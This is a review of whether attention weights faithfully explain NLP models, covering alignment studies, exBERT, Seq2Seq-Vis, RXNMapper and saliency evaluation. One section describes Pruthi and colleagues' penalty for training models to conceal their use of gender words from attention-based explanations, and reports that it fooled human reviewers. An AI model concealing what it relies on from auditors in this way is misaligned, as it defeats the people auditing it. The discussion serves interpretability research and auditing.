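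Part of the problem was which output word the attention was matched to. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) noticed that when a transformer has just produced "a" and is about to produce "student", its early layers attend to the source word for "a" and its later layers to the source word for "student". When they matched attention to the word just produced instead of the next one, the error rate of the best layer in their German-to-English model fell from 47.7 to 29.8, compared with 28.4 for the standard alignment program. A user who reads a line in an early layer as the source of the next word may therefore be looking at the source of the word just produced.

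Good alignment still doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, since a model may predict a word without relying on its source equivalent. Li and colleagues tested this by blanking out source words one at a time and measuring how much the probability of each output word fell. Measured against human alignments, the resulting German-to-English alignments had an error rate of 34 for words that depended mainly on the source and 65 for words that depended mainly on the English text so far. For the second group, a mismatch with the human alignment may correctly describe what the model did.

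### Models trained to hide what they use

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to use certain words while paying them almost no attention. They chose a set $I$ of words that the attention weights should not reveal, and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)$$

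where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight of word $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the chosen words receive half of the attention, the penalty is $0.69\lambda$. If they receive 1%, it is $0.01\lambda$.

In one task, Pruthi and colleagues trained models to tell physicians from surgeons by their biographies, using data selected so that gender was a useful clue. They penalized the models for attention to gender words. In an LSTM, the penalty cut this attention from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. In BERT, they penalized attention to these words from [CLS], the token whose vector the classifier uses. That attention fell from 13.9% to 0.01%, and accuracy stayed at 97.2%. Without gender words, the two models reached only 93.3% and 95.0%, so the penalized models must still have used them.

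It was harder to hide the relevant words in translation. An English-to-German model with a BLEU score of 24.4 originally gave 20.6% of its attention to the source words that an alignment program had matched to the output. Cutting this share to 7.0% lowered the score only to 23.7, but cutting it to 1.1% lowered the score to 20.6. Models with equal attention weights (18.5) or no attention (14.9) scored lower still.

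Pruthi and colleagues then showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of the examples with ordinary attention weights and for none with the manipulated weights, although the manipulated model was just as accurate and still used gender. When asked how well the highlights captured the reasons for the predictions, they gave the ordinary ones 3.00 out of 4 and the manipulated ones 2.67. Highlights from a model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also concealed the role of gender, but the students rated them only 1.00, because most of the attention fell on a single uninformative word.

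Three people are a very small sample, but the training results alone show that an auditor can't trust attention weights from a developer who may want to hide something. These results matter less to developers who inspect their own models with Seq2Seq-Vis or exBERT, since ordinary training includes no such penalty.

How the models hid the words matters for ordinary models too. Pruthi and colleagues took an LSTM trained to identify gender from pronouns and set the attention on the pronouns to zero. The LSTM was still right more than 99% of the time, because it had copied the pronouns' information into neighbouring hidden states. A simpler model, which couldn't move information between words, had learned longer vectors for the pronouns, which offset their small weights.

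### Mixed vectors, short vectors and special tokens

Transformers mix information between words in every layer. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to a hidden state. The word at the same position contributes less from layer to layer, but its contribution usually remains the largest, and most of the rest comes from nearby words. In one of GPT-2's last layers, a line to "nurse" therefore leads to a vector that may also contain information about "man" and "visited". The label "nurse" usually identifies the main source of that vector, but the head may be using other information in it.

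A head can also produce exactly the same output with different weights. In the base version of BERT, each value vector has 64 entries. The weights can change without affecting the output if the changes add up to zero and their effects cancel in all 64 entries. That makes 65 conditions, so such a change always exists for a text of more than 65 tokens. For a single head, this is an exact version of Jain and Wallace's counterfactual attention. Such a change isn't guaranteed to exist for the short sentences that people typically enter into exBERT.

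Attention weights also leave out the length of the vectors they multiply. Kobayashi and colleagues write the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, and $f$ combines the value calculation with the matrix that the layer applies to the head's output. What position $j$ adds is the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, so they measure its length instead of the weight alone. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, five times as much.

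In BERT, the typical spread in the length of $f(x)$ within a head was about 22% of the average, so for most words the weight is a reasonable guide to the size of the contribution. Special tokens are the main exception. The more attention a head gave to [SEP], the shorter that token's vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order). The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for commas and full stops, but only −0.06 for other tokens. When Kobayashi and colleagues took length into account, they found that [SEP] contributed little, despite the large share of attention that Clark and colleagues had found on it. This supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion that heads attend to [SEP] when their usual function doesn't apply.

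In the translation model, using vector length as well as attention weight lowered the best alignment error rate from 29.8 to 25.0, a smaller improvement than the one from matching attention to the right word. Length is also an incomplete measure of influence, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers may not use what a head has added.

GPT-2 and similar models, which read only from left to right, often give a lot of attention to the first token, whatever it is. This pattern is called an attention sink. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, a study from July 2026, encountered it while measuring how attention falls with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, average attention to the token 95 places back was 13% of the level at 5 places. At 100 places it jumped to 367%, because the token sampled there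 happened to be the first in the text. exBERT's switch for special tokens may not help, since the first token can be an ordinary word, such as "The" in the nurse sentence.

### Tests on newer language models

The July 2026 study also changed the attention of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models, to see whether their behaviour would change too. It added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head. At the strongest setting, this raised the average attention on those tokens by 16–24%. If that attention helped the models use earlier text, they should have improved.

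The models mostly did not improve. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B did up to 2.8 percentage points better at short distances and up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, but that result comes from only two runs. However, inserting new commas between clauses harmed predictions less than inserting random words did. The study concludes that these tokens help through the information in their hidden states rather than the amount of attention they receive.

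That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The study confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five places back, so the rise may have been smaller at the distances where nothing improved. The intervention also changed all heads in the same way, which could cancel out useful changes in some of them. Finally, an attention weight can be faithful even if raising it doesn't improve the output. Changing the weights sometimes made the output worse here, which shows that they do affect it.

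Another experiment in the study gave the models four invented facts and tested whether they ranked the right name above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84% of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5%. The study says this runs against what attention would predict, but OPT's attention falls off more slowly with distance than LLaMA's, so attention would predict OPT's higher score. Both models also did better at longer distances, where average attention was lower, which is better evidence for the study's view. But the longer distances also put more space between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

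Current attribution methods for language models often combine attention with other signals or do without it. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address a problem that also affects attention pictures: a model that writes out its reasoning uses its own earlier sentences as well as the prompt. Suppose an answer draws 30% on one prompt sentence and 70% on an intermediate step, and that step draws entirely on a second prompt sentence. A direct score would credit the second sentence with nothing, but it should get 70%. Walker and Ewetz put the direct influences into a matrix $A$, scaled so that those on each generated sentence sum to 1, and compute

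$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is direct influence, the second is influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

They tested the scores by replacing prompt sentences with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-scoring one, and tracking how quickly the original output became improbable. The result is an area under a curve, where lower is better. For Llama 3 8B on multi-step questions, a gradient method scored 0.474, and multiplying it by attention gave 0.470. Scoring each sentence by the effect of replacing it gave 0.341. With the matrix calculation, the three figures fell to 0.412, 0.418 and 0.307.

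The replacement method has an advantage in this test because both use the same end-of-text markers. But a method that substitutes plausible words scored 0.358 without the matrix, well ahead of both gradient versions. When the task was to list facts from the prompt, multiplying by attention worsened the gradient score for Qwen 3 8B from 0.210 to 0.235. Walker and Ewetz didn't score attention by itself, so their results show only that it added little to gradients.

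## Do the tools answer the charge of being plausible but unfaithful?

Hoover and colleagues gave the dispute as a reason for building exBERT. In their 2020 paper, they warn that relying on attention alone as a faithful explanation can lead to "faulty interpretations", citing Jain and Wallace as well as Wiegreffe and Pinter. They see the same risk in reading attention patterns without knowing what the attended vectors encode. They had given the warning in almost the same words in their 2019 preprint, again citing both papers.

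Strobelt and his coauthors changed how they described exBERT. In 2019 they wrote that it "helps intuitively explain what each attention-head has learned". By 2020 they presented it as a way to form hypotheses, and they added a paragraph on its limits. Seq2Seq-Vis predates the debate, and its paper has no such warning. Whether either tool avoids being plausible but unfaithful depends on what its other features add to the lines that show attention.

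### What corpus search adds

An attention weight measures how much of a vector the model mixes in, and corpus search helps the user guess what that vector contains. The 2019 preprint has a case in which the two point to different heads. Hoover and colleagues masked "escape" in a sentence about a girl who ran to a pub "to escape the din of her city". In layer 5, the heads together gave the most attention to "din", the object of the masked verb. In 18 of the 50 closest matches from the reference text, the most attended word was also a direct object.

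To find the heads behind this pattern, they first picked the six that attended most to "din". But a search with those six returned mostly objects of prepositions. Searching with heads 6 and 9 together came closer to the direct-object pattern, although it did not fully separate it from words like "the". A user who chose heads by line thickness would have picked a different set.

The search could also produce the expected bar chart by chance. Twelve heads can form 4,095 combinations, and the preprint doesn't report how many the authors tried. With enough attempts, some combination will probably match.

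Corpus search also corrected a first impression of GPT-2 in the 2020 paper. Several heads in the early layers seemed to detect "to" as part of a verb, as in "to attend", but the matches showed that they did not reliably distinguish it from the preposition "to". Hoover and colleagues therefore suspect that these heads respond to the word itself and not to its grammatical role. In another example, a BERT head linked "she" and "her" to "Kim". The search showed that this head tends to link pronouns to named entities and not to words like "woman" or "mother". The head may work out whom a pronoun refers to, but the search couldn't confirm this because the reference text had no labels for it.

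A reading of this kind can depend on the text collection, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and saved the 768 numbers that represent each sentence in the last layer. For one of these numbers, which they call neuron 221, they listed the sentences with the highest values in each collection. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates, and those from online novels described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

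Bolukbasi and colleagues then gave each list of ten sentences to two annotators, who looked for patterns without knowing which lists were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and in 14% of the random lists. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of the 768 numbers, produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%). There is no particular reason to expect BERT to use a random direction, so a clear pattern among the top examples for a direction is poor evidence that the model represents the matching concept there.

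They attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar vectors. The top sentences in almost any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. Some directions did keep their meaning. In a single collection, a word became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's range for 23–30% of the neuron-word pairs tested. The same trend held in all four collections for only about 1.6% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance.

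exBERT is less exposed to this problem than the experiment might suggest. It looks for the nearest neighbours of a word's complete vector, while Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences along one direction. Their own explanation assumes that near neighbours really are alike, and they left vectors for single words to later work. But exBERT always returns the 50 closest words that the reference text has to offer, however distant they are. If that text is *The Wizard of Oz*, a vector that encodes something about contract law will still get 50 matches from Dorothy's travels. A search by a single head is more exposed, since it compares only that head's 64 numbers. Seq2Seq-Vis has an advantage in this respect, because it searches sentences from the model's own training data.

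Even a reading that held up in every collection would show only what a vector encodes, not whether the model uses that information for the prediction in question. Testing that requires changing something and rerunning the model.

### Changing the weights or the words

Seq2Seq-Vis let users overwrite attention weights before Jain and Wallace published their experiments. Strobelt and colleagues followed a 2017 prototype by Lee, Shin and Kim. The user selects an output word, and each click on a source word gives that word more weight. The tool then replaces the model's weights at that position and shows the new output. In the paper's example, a model that converts dates has split its attention between an 8 and a 9 at the end of a year, and the user shifts the attention to one of them. Strobelt and colleagues use the example to explain the controls and draw no conclusion from it about attention.

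Jain and Wallace later ran the same kind of test at scale, changing attention weights and measuring how much the output changed. A single trial by hand can show that the weights matter for a particular word. If changing only the weights at that position changes the output, then the output depended on them in some way, although the new mixture of source vectors may be unlike any that occurred in the decoder's training.

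A trial in which the word stays the same shows much less than one in which it changes. The word's probability may have dropped from 0.9 to 0.5 without another word overtaking it, so the user has to check the probability bars too. The new weights may also favour a position that holds similar information. The result also depends on which replacement weights are used. In the German–English model that Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar tested, function words stayed the same more often when the weights were made equal than when they were shuffled. Someone who tried only one replacement on one word could therefore get the impression that the word depends on the attention weights, or that it doesn't.

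The control would have strengthened the "dunkel" diagnosis, in which the analyst ruled out an attention error because the line to "dunkel" was thick. A thick line can still leave some weight on other words. Since "to" was only slightly more probable than "dark", moving that weight to "dunkel" might have put "dark" first, in which case attention would have been part of the cause. If "to" had stayed ahead, the analyst would have had better grounds for looking for the error elsewhere.

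The exBERT papers describe no such control. Selecting heads changes what the user sees and searches for, but not what the model computes. The user can still change the input. When Hoover and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "doctor", GPT-2's prediction switched from "her" to "him". Their original sentence continues "him to attend to his patients", but GPT-2 gave "him" a probability of only 6% after "nurse".

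The similar attention patterns in the last three layers don't mean that attention played no part. Even if a head's weights $\alpha_j$ are identical in the two sentences, its outputs still differ by

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\big(v_j^{\text{nurse}} - v_j^{\text{doctor}}\big)$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$. The information that separates the two sentences can travel in the vectors while the weights stay put, and a user who compared only the lines in those layers would have found no trace of the bias. Corpus search might have revealed a difference between the vectors, but the authors report no search for this example. They also compared the patterns by eye, and only in three layers.

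### A chemistry tool that began as a picture

If attention pictures are a source of hypotheses, we should judge them by whether any of those hypotheses survive testing. The best-documented case comes from chemistry. In *Extraction of organic chemistry grammar from unsupervised learning of chemical reactions* (2021), Schwaller, Hoover, Strobelt and colleagues trained a transformer on 2.8 million reaction records from patents. Each record is a line of text with symbols for the atoms and bonds, and the model was trained to fill in hidden symbols. The researchers did not give it atom maps, which show which atom of the starting materials each atom of the product came from and are laborious to work out.

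When the team looked at the attention patterns, they noticed heads that linked atoms in the product to the matching atoms in the starting materials. They turned the observation into a program called RXNMapper, which works as follows:

1. For a chosen head, it adds the attention from each product atom to each starting atom to the attention in the opposite direction.
2. It matches the product atom with the strongest link first, and allows only matches between atoms of the same element.
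3. It multiplies the attention between the neighbours of the two matched atoms, because neighbouring atoms often stay together in a reaction.
4. It repeats this until every product atom has a partner.

The restriction to the same element made almost no difference, so the head had evidently learned that rule already. The researchers added the multiplier, so the program's accuracy is not the accuracy of the raw weights.

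Schwaller and colleagues used 996 reactions with known maps to choose the best combination of model, layer, head and multiplier. On 49,000 other reactions, the program's maps matched the reference maps 96.8% of the time. They checked the 1,551 mismatches by hand and judged the program's map to be wrong in only 284 cases and better than the reference in 436. After they removed questionable reactions and counted equivalent maps as correct, the 96.8% figure rose to 99.4%.

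Later tests were less favorable but did not overturn the result. In *RXNMapper-v2*, Grandjean, Raffaud and colleagues (2026) found typing errors, wrong maps and ambiguous reactions in the dataset originally used to choose the head. On three other benchmarks, the original program scored 86.4%, 85.1% and 96.8%. They retrained the model, tried every head in the last three layers at 150 stages of training, and kept the combination that mapped atoms best on a cleaner set of reactions. This raised the scores to 89.1%, 87.3% and 97.3%. The benchmark with the lowest scores covers a much wider range of chemistry than the one with the highest, which probably explains much of the gap between them.

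These figures compare the head's weights with chemistry, so they don't show whether the model's predictions depend on the head. To test faithfulness, one could hide an atom, overwrite the head's weights, and see whether the model gets worse at filling in the atom. Schwaller and colleagues call atom-mapping a "key signal" that the model learns, but their article describes no such experiment.

The model may well use the head, since training rewards only correct predictions and tracking atoms through a reaction should help with those. But the team found more than one such head, so if one were disabled, another might still track the atoms. The exBERT preprint cites research by Voita and colleagues in which a transformer kept its performance after losing some of its heads.

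This hardly matters to a chemist who wants correct atom maps. In *Human interaction and collaboration with ML models*, an undated set of slides, Strobelt concludes from the project that deep learning can be "a complex statistical tool to discover latent characteristics", and that visualization can help people read the statistics. This claim is about finding patterns in data, and it can be true even if the attention weights explain none of the model's predictions.

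### Strobelt's later papers on explanation

The exBERT papers cite both sides of the attention dispute without choosing between them. *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models* (Brath, Keim and colleagues, 2023), a position paper, gives the fullest account of what Strobelt and his co-authors expect from visualizations. They write that visualizations rarely help to confirm formal hypotheses quantitatively, and they warn that people can misunderstand what can be inferred from them. They recommend visualization for open-ended exploration, which can lead to hypotheses to test later.

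Yet Brath and colleagues also return to the "dunkel" sentence and again rule out attention as a likely cause of the error because the line goes to the right word. They don't test this by changing the weights. They also treat an attention picture as evidence of gender bias in BERT, because "she" attends to "nurse" and "he" to "doctor". The same page has better evidence of bias. Given "Jane worked as a", a model's top suggestions are waitress, teacher and nurse, while for Jim they are mechanic, carpenter and salesman. This comparison measures the bias in the output directly, while the attention picture at most suggests where in the model to look for it.

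Two other papers co-written by Strobelt deal with saliency methods, which score input features by their importance to an output. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) measure how well the features a method highlights match those that people have marked. One of their scores divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one set. If people mark four words and the method highlights three, including two that people marked, the score is 2/5. Boggust and colleagues call the fidelity of saliency methods a critical area of research but "an orthogonal issue" to their own.

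In practice, plausibility and faithfulness are hard to keep apart. In one case study, a dermatologist examined a skin cancer classifier and saw many images in which the highlights lay outside the lesion. "I would discard the model," the dermatologist concluded. That reaction was sensible if the highlights were faithful, but it may have been a mistake if they weren't. In another case study, a researcher gained confidence in a saliency method they had helped develop because its highlights mostly fell within the text that people had marked. This agreement makes the highlights plausible, but it supports their faithfulness only if the model relies on the same words as people do.

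*Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) advises researchers to compare highlights with human annotations only where they know that the model relies on the annotated features. It also calls faithfulness "too broad of a goal" for evaluating saliency methods and proposes narrower properties. *Input sensitivity* means that a feature gets a high score if changing it changes the output. *Label sensitivity* means that the scores change when the user asks about a different output. *Model sensitivity* means that they change when the model changes in a meaningful way. A separate property, *perceptual correspondence*, means that the picture gives a correct impression of the scores.

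These distinctions help with attention weights too. Attention has no label sensitivity, because the model computes one set of weights at each step and uses it for every candidate word. The line to "dunkel" is as thick for "to" as for "dark", so it can't explain why one word scored higher than the other. The nurse example is inconclusive on input sensitivity. Replacing the noun changed the prediction, so the noun should have a high weight, but its weight could have been high in both sentences or low in both. Perceptual correspondence is a problem when exBERT hides the special tokens and enlarges the remaining weights.

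Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people, including machine-learning researchers, a radiologist and a computational biologist, to see whether such distinctions matter to users. The eight who had used saliency methods had chosen them largely because the methods were popular. One developer at first expected every method to be faithful, then decided that label and model sensitivity were essential and input sensitivity was not.

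The papers on Seq2Seq-Vis and exBERT contain much less evidence about users, so they don't establish that the pictures are plausible either. While designing Seq2Seq-Vis, Strobelt and colleagues met regularly with experts, who tried prototypes and rejected one display of hidden states as too noisy. Two months after the release, Strobelt's team counted more than 5,500 page views and 156 stars on GitHub. The exBERT papers report no user study.

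Strobelt and Gehrmann tested another of their tools, GLTR, with human readers. It highlights each word in a text according to how highly a language model ranks it as the next word. According to Strobelt, 35 students distinguished machine-written from human-written texts with 54.2% accuracy without the highlights and 72.3% with them. The researchers could score the students' answers because they knew how each text had been written. A similar study of attention pictures would need models whose mistakes have a known cause, such as one the experimenters had planted.
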